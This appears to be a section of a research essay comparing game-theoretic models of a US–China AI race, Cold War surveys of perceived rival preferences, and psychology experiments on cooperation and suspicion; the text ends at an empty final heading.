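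## Published models of the AI race and why they disagree about the game

The models in the previous section take the payoffs as given and predict what suspicious governments will do. Other analysts have tried to derive the payoffs of an AI race from assumptions about the technology and about what states want. Most have the United States and China in mind, yet they arrive at different games, usually because they differ on one or two assumptions.

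### One model, two games

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, name the prisoner's dilemma in their title, but their model can produce either game. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff V₁, while the other gets a smaller payoff V₂ from adopting the technology later. If both restrain or both race, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance of being first falls to x. Racing takes effort away from reducing risk, so if either country races, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

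Suppose V₁ is 10, V₂ is 2 and x is one quarter. Mutual restraint is worth half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6. A country that races alone has a three-quarters chance of being first, so it expects 8 − c. A mutual race is worth 6 − c, and restraining alone is worth 4 − c. Changing c from 1 to 3 changes the game:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 |
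| Both race (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Restrain alone (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

Racing alone adds 0.25 to a country's chance of being first, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so racing alone changes the country's expected payoff by 2 − c. T is therefore above R when c is 1 and below R when c is 3. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is less.

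The same two quantities determine how much trust is needed for restraint. With these payoffs, the threshold from the previous section simplifies to the gain from racing divided by c. If c is 3, country A needs to think there is at least a two-thirds chance that country B will restrain itself. If c is 10, a one-fifth chance is enough. If c is 1, the threshold is 2, and no amount of trust is enough because a probability can't exceed 1.

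A short-lived lead can also change the game. If the losing country could quickly copy the winner, so that V₂ was 7, racing would gain only 0.75, and the game would be a stag hunt even with c at 1.

In this model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so restraint can only make its arrival safer. The cost c is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that holds back while its rival races therefore faces the full danger anyway and gives up part of its chance of being first, so racing is always the best reply to racing. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later models could make the danger greater when both countries race.

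### What winning would cost the winner

Katzke and Futerman start from their opponents' premises and conclude that the AI race is a stag hunt. Those opponents include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and also that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these premises they derive the dangers to the winner mentioned in the first section: war, loss of control and unchecked power at home.

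A superintelligence that could defeat any military could also cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would then have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that they hoped to contain. A project that needed huge data centres would be hard to keep secret. Spies could help rivals copy the work and keep up, but shutting spies out would give rivals more reason to attack.

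The advantage would also have to appear suddenly, because rivals could match or stop a slow advance. But sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Unchecked power at home would also conflict with the project's aim of defending democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. When only one country races, their table gives 2 to the country that restrains and 0 to the one that races. That would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text, so the two numbers are probably swapped. With them corrected (R = 10, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), restraint is at least as good as racing for a country that sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will restrain too. This is why they think imperfect verification would be enough.

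In another example from the same paper, restraint requires much more confidence in the rival. The United States is about to complete a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state focused on survival would go ahead. This is still a stag hunt, because the United States would prefer mutual restraint to a 10 percent chance of disaster, but it would stop only if it was more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back.

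Both examples are stag hunts, but cooperating requires 11 percent confidence that the rival will also cooperate in one and 90 percent in the other. The 90 percent example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy, and including them would make racing less attractive. Even so, anyone who thinks falling behind would be nearly as bad as extinction needs far better verification than one would expect from the payoff table.

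Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe, C, vary. In their model, each country either races or pauses temporarily, which makes safety as high as possible. One country still wins in the end. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which does harm C to each country, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

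If the countries are equally capable, W is 1 and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, racing against a paused rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country does best by matching the other, and the game is a stag hunt.
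- If C is above about 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

Unlike in the RAND model, a country can reduce the danger by holding back alone, because it might still win and would then do so safely. A high enough cost therefore leads both countries to pause even if they don't trust each other. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to reach. With W at 0.7, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about what it takes to win also lowers them, because cutting corners then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

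If catastrophe means extinction, many people would say it is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. On that view, both countries should pause now. Roussel and colleagues think competition still dominates, which in their model suggests that governments see the harm as much smaller, or winning as very valuable. They argue that the perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters from scientists, American opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but it is weak evidence of how the leaders who would have to order a pause weigh catastrophe against victory.

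In the model, two countries can also agree on every fact, understand each other correctly, and still want different things. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. With W at 1 and the same low uncertainty, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4. The country behind keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

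### Countries that care about their lead

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is mainly about how AI will change work, but it includes a short model of the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each country does as little of it as possible.

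In this model, the rivalry term ψ affects whether a mutual race leaves both countries worse off than mutual restraint, but not whether they race. Suppose restraint adds 1 to a country's capability and racing adds 2. Then T is 2 − ψ, R is 1 − ψ, P is 2 − 2ψ and S is 1 − 2ψ. Racing gains a country 1 whatever its rival does and whatever ψ is, so it would race even if ψ were zero. Mutual restraint is better than a mutual race only if ψ is above 1. Otherwise there is no dilemma, because both countries do at least as well by racing, by this measure of security.

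Racing is dominant because the payoffs leave out the danger of AI. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that a country faces the risk of domination immediately, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. If we subtract a shared loss of more than 1 whenever either country races, the game becomes a stag hunt, however large ψ is, so even a country that cares a great deal about its lead can prefer mutual restraint.

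Concern for relative power matters more if a country can hold its rival back directly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage if they play only once.

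Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and new "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes restraint easier. Adding dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, makes the rivalry more stable and could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. Root's starting point is much more hostile than Katzke and Futerman's, but in both models shared danger gives the countries a reason to cooperate.

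The threat of sabotage can also keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system modelled on nuclear deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If states believe the threat, T falls, perhaps below R. Deterrence requires that a rival can see the bid and respond before it succeeds. Root's single-round game leaves no time for such a response, so a threat to retaliate can't deter anyone.

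### What a rival can see, and when

In many of these models, both countries choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the version where each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives, restraint can survive even with the c = 1 payoffs if restraining earns more in the meantime than racing alone does.

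How much higher the payoff from restraint must be depends on how close AGI is. If a round is a year and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each one, the payoff must be about 0.11 higher per year. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be 1 higher. A government that expects AGI in about ten years could therefore find restraint worthwhile while one that expects it in two years does not, even if they agree about everything else.

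Restraint may not earn a country more than racing while its rival holds back, since a country that races may also get better products sooner. Abraham and colleagues find a condition that is easier to meet if each country responds to a breach by racing permanently. If AGI is far enough away, mutual restraint then only has to earn more than a mutual race, provided the countries can detect a breach.

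In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their development speed at any moment, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low, while if it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the firms slow down so that safety research can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

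Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they both raced, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together once that risk exceeds 5 percent a year. Either firm may still be tempted to break away.

A firm is more tempted to race ahead if it can keep new capabilities private before deploying them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The longer it can hide them, the harder pacing is to sustain. A country's secret training runs would have the same effect.

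Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied firms that can stop for good but find out only later whether a rival has stopped. Each also fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops. In one of their numerical examples, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If we treat the example's unit of time as a year, the result depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive on average:

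| Average delay | What can happen between two firms that are willing to stop |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| About 7 to 28 months | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Certain racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium, but some chance of it may remain |

Faster news therefore makes the outcome worse at first, and better only once the news is very fast. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof before stopping risks disaster in the meantime, so it may prefer to stop on an agreed date. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less risky, and each firm waits for the other. When news is very fast, going first is better than racing forever, because a willing rival will soon follow. The exact delays depend on the example's assumption that disaster would come after about a year of racing on average, so they matter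 less than the pattern. A modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement that depended on both sides stopping together.

### The assumptions side by side

| Model | Value of winning | Chance of losing control | Weight on relative power | Can a rival see cheating? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Military dominance, but at the risk of war and tyranny | No figure, but higher in a race | Falling under a rival's power is among the worst outcomes | Largely, because data centres are visible | Stag hunt |
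| Roussel and colleagues | 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss | 15 percent if the winner raced, otherwise zero | Set by W | Not in a single round | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or a pause by one or both sides, depending on C |
| Abraham and colleagues | V₁ for the winner, V₂ for the loser | Part of the shared cost c | None beyond the gap between V₁ and V₂ | Not in a single round; punishment in the longer version requires it | Prisoner's dilemma if c is small, stag hunt if it is large |
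| Root | AGI may bring "wonder weapons" | Added only in the last version | Strong enough to make sabotage pay | No chance to respond in a single round | Prisoner's dilemma at first; accumulated danger may allow cooperation |
| Catalini and colleagues | More capability | Left out of the payoffs | Set by ψ | Not modelled | Racing is dominant |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Higher profits | Rises as AI gets further ahead of safety | A rival's progress lowers profits | At once, or after a delay | Racing only, both outcomes or pacing only, as risk rises |

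The assumed harm from a catastrophe explains more of the disagreement than any other column. Racing dominates when that harm is small or missing from the payoffs. As it grows relative to the value of a lead, mutual restraint becomes stable. Which of the two games applies therefore depends partly on how the technology will behave, and more evidence about a rival's character won't settle that.

The models also define restraint differently, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. In Katzke and Futerman's game, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND model and in Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still wins but takes more care. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development continues as fast as safety allows. An argument that countries could keep to a slower pace doesn't show that they could keep to a ban.

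The choice of game can also depend on how an analyst labels the situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In several of these models, restraint means slowing down to adopt safe practices, so the same decision could go into either category, depending on whether the analyst thinks first of the lead or of the danger.

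### When both players get the same game

In most of these models, both countries also see the game the same way. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both leave differing beliefs to later work. Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand what superintelligence would mean, and suggest that two states could build trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. That would work only if both drew the same conclusions about the danger.

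None of the AI-race models discussed here is a hypergame, though some include uncertainty. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, but both firms start with the same probability that it would. Patell and Guest likewise give both countries the same initial odds that the leader is aggressive. In both models, the players are uncertain but agree on the structure of the game.

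The RAND payoffs show what this leaves out. Suppose A thinks c is 3, B thinks it is 1, and each assumes the other agrees. A sees a stag hunt and restrains, hoping for the better equilibrium. B sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. A gets 1 and B gets 7, each by its own reckoning. The RAND model doesn't predict this result for any single value of c. It predicts that both race when c is 1, and that both race or both restrain when c is 3.

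Each side is then likely to misunderstand what happened. A believes B also puts the cost at 3, so it can explain B's racing only by supposing that B expected A to race. A might offer inspections and promises, but reassurance won't change B's choice. B believes A also puts the cost at 1, so it sees A's restraint as a blunder or a trick and may start searching for a secret project. Evidence about c, perhaps from joint research on how AI systems fail, could bring their estimates closer, but neither side has a reason to propose such research while it thinks they already agree.

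An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose both countries think c is 3, but each believes the other thinks it is 1. Both race. An analyst who assumed that they saw the same game would conclude from the race that neither was very worried about the danger, and might recommend a campaign to convince them of it. But both are already convinced, and each needs to learn that its rival is too.

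Assuming that rivals see the same game keeps a model simple enough to show the separate effects of the danger and of the value of a lead. It also leaves an analyst fewer ways to reach whatever result they wanted. The assumption is a problem when someone uses the model to advise a government, because the advice may depend on the rivals sharing a view of the game, and nobody has checked that they do.

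The variety of published models gives some reason to doubt that agreement. If analysts with much the same public evidence write down different games, two governments with separate intelligence services and different interests could easily do so too. But analysts sometimes choose assumptions to make a point. Katzke and Futerman adopt their opponents' premises to argue for the opposite conclusion, and Root builds up from a deliberately simple case. We therefore can't infer from the analysts' disagreements how differently the two governments see the game.

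## Surveys of what rivals want and what they think the other wants

One way to find out whether two rivals see the same game is to ask people on both sides what they want and what they think the other side wants. The best-known attempt was made during the nuclear arms race, when theorists had much the same dispute about the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The perceptual dilemma

Most game theorists at the time treated the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In 1985 Plous compared that model with his surveys of the US Senate and the stand-ins for the Soviet elite, and with public statements by American and Soviet politicians.

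The prisoner's dilemma model assumes that both sides are looking at the same payoff table. Plous concluded that they were looking at different ones, and that neither table was right. Each superpower most wanted mutual disarmament but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. If we treat arming as racing and disarming as restraint, the same pattern applies to both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Its own ranking | The ranking its rival attributes to it |
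|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 1st | 2nd |
| It alone races (T) | 2nd | 1st |
| Both race (P) | 3rd | 3rd |
| It alone restrains (S) | 4th | 4th |

Plous's argument depends on which outcome comes first in each column. The lower rankings in the table follow the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but some of them could change without ending the race. For example, if the rival seemed to prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, a pattern called deadlock, it would still look certain to race, so the other country would race too. The difference matters to diplomats, however, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma might sign a treaty with large enough penalties for cheating, while a rival in deadlock doesn't want the treaty.

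After the Soviet Union collapsed, *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) reexamined whether the race was a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma.

### How it looked from Australia

A later Australian study tested the idea on outsiders by surveying federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups about the two superpowers. The groups differed, but overall they saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma. Respondents often thought that both superpowers were aggressive and that a nuclear war was not unlikely.

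The two studies agree that people tend to think a superpower other than their own would like to arm alone, but they disagree about whether that belief is true. The Australian answers are hard to interpret on this second point because Australians had no superpower of their own to speak for, so all their answers were preferences they attributed to others. The evidence that a superpower most wanted mutual disarmament came from its own people, from others standing in for them, or from its politicians' speeches.

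The Australians may have been right, since they had less reason to flatter either superpower and could see that both wanted an advantage. Or they may have mistaken fear for ambition, as the superpowers did. We can't tell from the Australian survey which explanation is correct.

### Can the answers be trusted?

A politician who says that their country would rather disarm together than gain an advantage is giving a respectable answer, whether or not it is true. If both superpowers really had prisoner's-dilemma preferences, and respondents on each side hid this about their own country but described the rival accurately, the results would look exactly like the table above. The results therefore fit both a perceptual dilemma and a real prisoner's dilemma in which each side misreports its own preferences.

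Secret government papers are a better check than public declarations, because governments have even more reason than survey respondents to sound peaceful in public. In May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, according to *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011). If so, the United States was negotiating over a treaty it didn't want, and its preferences fit neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, since a country in either game prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The talks took place thirty years before Plous's study, and American preferences may have changed by then.

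Plous may well be right that by the 1980s the superpowers preferred mutual disarmament. Each could already destroy the other, so a larger arsenal was expensive and of little use. Self-flattery is also less of a problem when people describe a rival than when they describe themselves. If American leaders believed that the Soviet Union would arm whatever the United States did, they had a reason to arm, whether or not they were honest about their own wishes.

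The use of substitutes for the Soviet elite affects only part of Plous's result. He could learn what Americans wanted and what they thought the Soviet Union wanted without Soviet respondents, but he needed good evidence of Soviet preferences to show that the Americans were wrong. Substitutes may not provide that evidence, because they may know a country's official arguments without knowing what its leaders would do with an advantage. Without it, the American responses are equally consistent with a perceptual dilemma and with justified suspicion.

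Researchers can also use written sources to study people they can't question. *Perceived Images*, a comparison of Soviet and American views by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), drew on academic literature for the American side, though academics don't necessarily share officials' beliefs. It also examined American assumptions about how the Soviet Union saw the United States, a further layer of belief that a ranking of outcomes leaves out.

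Americans didn't always assume the worst about Soviet aims. According to a statement in a U.S. Senate hearing record from the early 1970s, the United States had entered talks on limiting strategic weapons in the mistaken belief that both sides wanted strategic stability as Americans defined it. If that was right, some American officials had projected their own preferences onto the Soviet Union while others were attributing hostile ones to it. A survey of the Senate would not show which group was running the talks.

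Plous's model is difficult to refute by looking at what rivals do instead of what they say, because a perceptual dilemma is equally consistent with unanswered restraint and a mutual race. NIPP (2021), which published Trachtenberg and colleagues' study of the arms race, reports virtually no evidence that American restraint led to restraint by a rival, but the model allows for that result.

### From opinions to a government's choice

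Even honest answers from the right people don't establish a national preference. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If 66 of 100 senators rank mutual restraint first, a survey would show a large majority for it, but the other 34 could still block a treaty if all 100 voted according to their preferences.

Averaging responses can also hide what most respondents prefer. Suppose senators rate each outcome from 0 to 10. Sixty of them give mutual restraint 7 and racing alone 6, while the other forty give mutual restraint 3 and racing alone 10. The averages are 5.4 for mutual restraint and 7.6 for racing alone, so the average senator appears to be in a prisoner's dilemma, although most senators are not. Researchers should therefore classify each respondent by their own ranking before combining the results.

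Interests like the Soviet defence industry can also keep a programme going regardless of what most politicians want. Opinions still matter, because such interests can argue for the programme more easily if most senators believe the rival is sure to race.

### What Americans say about AI

Several polls of Americans in the autumn of 2026 found broad support for slowing AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press on a poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

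Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four views of what American AI companies should do, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, was supported by 86 percent and opposed by 9 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

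These answers describe Americans' own preferences but don't identify the game. One person may want American companies to stop until systems are safe whatever China does, while another may give the same answer assuming that China would stop too. A poll that doesn't mention the rival can't distinguish between them.

The Politico Poll came closer by asking about the consequences of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, also prioritised keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

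This split may not separate people who see a stag hunt from people who see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who refuses to fall behind may only be saying that a mutual race (P) is better than holding back alone (S), which is true in both games. Those who accept the risk of falling behind may think AI is so dangerous that restraint is worthwhile even if China races, or they may not expect China to take much advantage of America's restraint. To tell the two games apart, a pollster would have to ask whether America should race if China had stopped.

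What people want may also depend on the kind of danger they have in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of AI that nobody controls is a reason to want everyone to slow down. People who fear misuse may want that too, but if they have a rival government in mind, they may prefer their own country to develop advanced AI first.

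More than a third of Americans saw China, rather than the United States, as the world leader in AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Seth (2026) reported in July in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. This belief affects how risky restraint seems, since a country that thinks it is behind may fear that a pause would make its position permanent. It is separate from beliefs about what China wants, because people who agree on whether China leads could still disagree about whether it would be willing to stop.

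In 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but President Trump resisted a slowdown because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. China could not have predicted American policy from the polls alone.

### Surveys that include China

In two international surveys from 2026, people in China and the United States answered the same questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured support for different features of AI regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while Americans showed no clear preference. Some Chinese respondents may support limits on AI but not a treaty that gives foreigners a say in them. Their preference for national regulation doesn't mean that they wanted to race, because a government can restrict its own companies without an international agreement.

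The survey also compared elites with everyone else, defining elites as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Overall, elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If the same is true of officials, polls of the general public overstate how much officials want restraint. But well-paid managers are only a rough proxy for officials, much as Plous's substitutes were for the Soviet elite.

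*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) used a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. The questions covered military uses of AI, opposition to weapons that kill without human control, trust in the major powers, and hawkish or dovish views on foreign policy. Researchers can therefore compare a person's own views with their trust in a rival, which most polls don't allow.

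Trust in a country differs from a belief about its preferences. An American might distrust China because they think it wants to dominate others, because they think it would hide an accident, or because they dislike its political system. Only the first reason clearly implies that China would race against a restrained America. A person could distrust China and still believe that its leaders are too afraid of losing control of AI to want a race.

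Unlike Plous's study, none of these results pairs people's own ranking of the four outcomes with the ranking they attribute to the rival. They also come from the public, not from officials or AI researchers. They therefore can't show whether the United States and China are in a perceptual dilemma over AI.

### Questions that would measure both

A survey could fill this gap with a few questions, asked in the same form in both countries:

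1. How would you rank these outcomes for your own country: both countries hold back, only yours races, both race, or only yours holds back?
2. How do you think the other country's leaders would rank the same outcomes for theirs?
3. How do you think those leaders believe your country's leaders would rank them?
4. If inspectors confirmed that the other country was holding back, should yours race? Would the other country race if inspectors confirmed that yours was holding back?
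5. How likely is it that a race would end in a catastrophe for both countries, and what do you think the other country's leaders would say?

The survey would have to define "hold back", since a person might support a slower pace but oppose a ban. The question about catastrophe would show whether people disagree about the technology's risks or only about what the other side wants, but not whose estimate of the risks was right.

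Researchers could then compare what one country's respondents believe with what the other's report. Suppose they asked officials in both countries and got one of these results:

| Chinese officials who put mutual restraint first | American officials who think China's leaders do | What the answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 25 percent | Americans are too suspicious |
| 25 percent | 25 percent | American suspicion is largely justified |
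| 25 percent | 70 percent | Americans are too trusting |

A perceptual dilemma would require the first result to hold for both rivals. Existing polls of Americans can't distinguish between the three rows because they have no data for either column.

Wording could easily distort the answers. In a Cold War experiment, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a proposal for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. Ninety percent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States when told it came from Ronald Reagan, but only 44 percent did when told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. A survey on AI competition should therefore leave out who proposed mutual restraint, or vary the proposer at random and compare the results.

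Self-flattery is harder to remove. One method for reducing it is a list experiment, which hides each person's answer from the researcher. Half the respondents see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The others do the same with those four plus a fifth, such as "My country should race even if its rival has stopped." If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40 percent of people agree with the fifth statement.

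With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 40 percent would be about 12 points if individual answers typically vary by one statement. With 100 senators it would be nearly 40 points, so the method works for the public but is almost useless for a small elite. Officials might also refuse to answer, and Chinese respondents may hesitate to contradict their government's stated position. Researchers could interview retired officials and advisers from both countries in confidence, but these would again be substitutes for the people who make the decision.

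## Experiments with people and with language models

An experimenter can try to change what people believe about a rival and see who still races, whereas a survey can only record the beliefs they already hold.

### Restraining first

Plous followed his survey of the arms race with an experiment of this kind, published in 1987. Some subjects faced a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. The rival either matched what the subject did ("Status Quo") or began by cooperating unconditionally and switched to matching later ("Disarmament Initiatives").

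Subjects in both games kept competing against a rival that only matched their moves, and their attitudes and emotions stayed competitive. When the rival cooperated first, subjects in the perceptual dilemma cooperated significantly more than those in the prisoner's dilemma.

Matching limits how much a hostile rival can gain, but it can't correct a false belief in a player who starts by racing. The player races because it expects the rival to race, and when the rival matches, the player sees what it expected. Unprovoked restraint by the rival is evidence that the false belief doesn't easily explain. A player who then comes to expect restraint will also restrain itself if it has stag-hunt payoffs, but will keep racing if it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs.

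A rival's reaction to restraint is therefore evidence of which game it is in, and a government that only matches its rival's moves may never see that evidence. Gorbachev's unilateral steps at the end of the Cold War were closer to Disarmament Initiatives than to Status Quo. Disarmament Initiatives would be harder to use with AI, because a rival might suspect that training was continuing in secret during a pause.

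### How competitors create their own evidence

Hypergame theory leaves open where mistaken beliefs about a rival come from. One answer came from Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, who drew on earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. They inferred that competitive people believe everyone else is competitive, while cooperative people believe that others vary. The mechanism has four steps:

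1. A competitive player races from the start.
2. A cooperative partner restrains at first, loses by it and begins to race in self-defence.
3. The competitive player sees a partner who races and decides that the partner was competitive all along.
4. The same thing happens with the next partner, and the competitive player's belief grows stronger.

Suppose a competitive player who always races meets ten partners and plays ten rounds with each. Five of the partners also always race. The other five restrain in the first round and then copy the player's last move. The competitive player sees restraint in only 5 of the 100 rounds, all of them first rounds, and could easily attribute it to naivety. A cooperative player who restrains first and then copies would see restraint in 50 rounds with the same partners. Both players could report their experience honestly and still disagree strongly about what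 people are like.

If this is right, a government that really prefers to race could be sincere when it says that aggressive rivals surround it. It has seen little but aggression, because it provoked much of what it saw. Evidence that officials are truly afraid of a rival therefore doesn't show that their country would stop racing if the rival did.

Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis, because a chart of people's own competitiveness against what they expect of others should be wide at the cooperative end and narrow to a point at the competitive end. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981) tested it again in *Role enactment versus typology* and noted that earlier tests had left its validity in some doubt. Suspicion may also be more widespread than the hypothesis allows. A textbook chapter from Lumen Learning cites research by Sattler and Kerr that people generally expect others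 to compete, and adds that they tend to interpret others' behaviour as competitive even when it isn't. If so, cooperative people may start with the same suspicion and lose it only if they meet enough cooperative partners.

But the four steps can happen without two fixed types of people. One player only has to race first and overlook its effect on the other, as Acheson did when he read Chinese intervention in Korea as plain hostility.

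### Changing the name of the game

In experiments published in 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. The rules and the money were the same. Among American students, about a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the first round of the Community Game. The name also had a strong effect in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

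People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions did not separate the cooperators from the defectors. They also greatly underestimated how much the game's name would matter. Analysts who study the personalities of a rival's leaders may be making a similar mistake.

The name may have changed what players wanted, by making it feel worse to take advantage of a partner in a "community". It may also have changed what they expected, by making players who were willing to cooperate with a cooperator more confident of meeting one. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later tested these explanations by having one player move first and the other see that move before replying. The effect of the name disappeared, which suggests that the name mainly affected players' beliefs about each other.

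Both players in these experiments heard the same name for the game. Two governments might not, if one describes AI as an arms race and the other describes it as a shared problem. If one player restrains two thirds of the time, as in the Community Game, and the other one third of the time, as in the Wall Street Game, and they choose independently, both restrain in the first round in 2 cases out of 9. Two Community players would both restrain in 4 cases out of 9, and two Wall Street players in 1. The most common result with mismatched names, in 4 cases out of 9, is that only the Community player restrains. That player would then have some reason to rename the game.

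Outside the laboratory, nobody tells players what the game is called, so they have to decide for themselves. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2011), in *Games Groups Play*, argued that people describe the same conflict between groups as different games, and that these descriptions influence the parties' behaviour and the outcome. Each side can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so there are 576 possible descriptions. But in research that Halevy discussed in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), 70 percent or more of people fitted the conflicts they were shown into just four games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and maximizing difference, in which a side always gets a higher payoff by cooperating and the only reason to compete is to finish ahead. The same research, published in 2012, linked the game people had in mind to how much they cooperated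 and whether they used deception in negotiations.

In all four games, both sides rank the outcomes the same way. This excludes the perceptual dilemma, in which a person thinks the rival ranks them differently. In the hypergame example, A saw a stag hunt and assumed that B did too. Such mistakes should be common if most people find it natural to assume that the other side wants what they want. However, people judging somebody else's conflict have less reason than the parties to think one side is nobler, so the parties themselves may favor the four games less.

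### An AI race played for money

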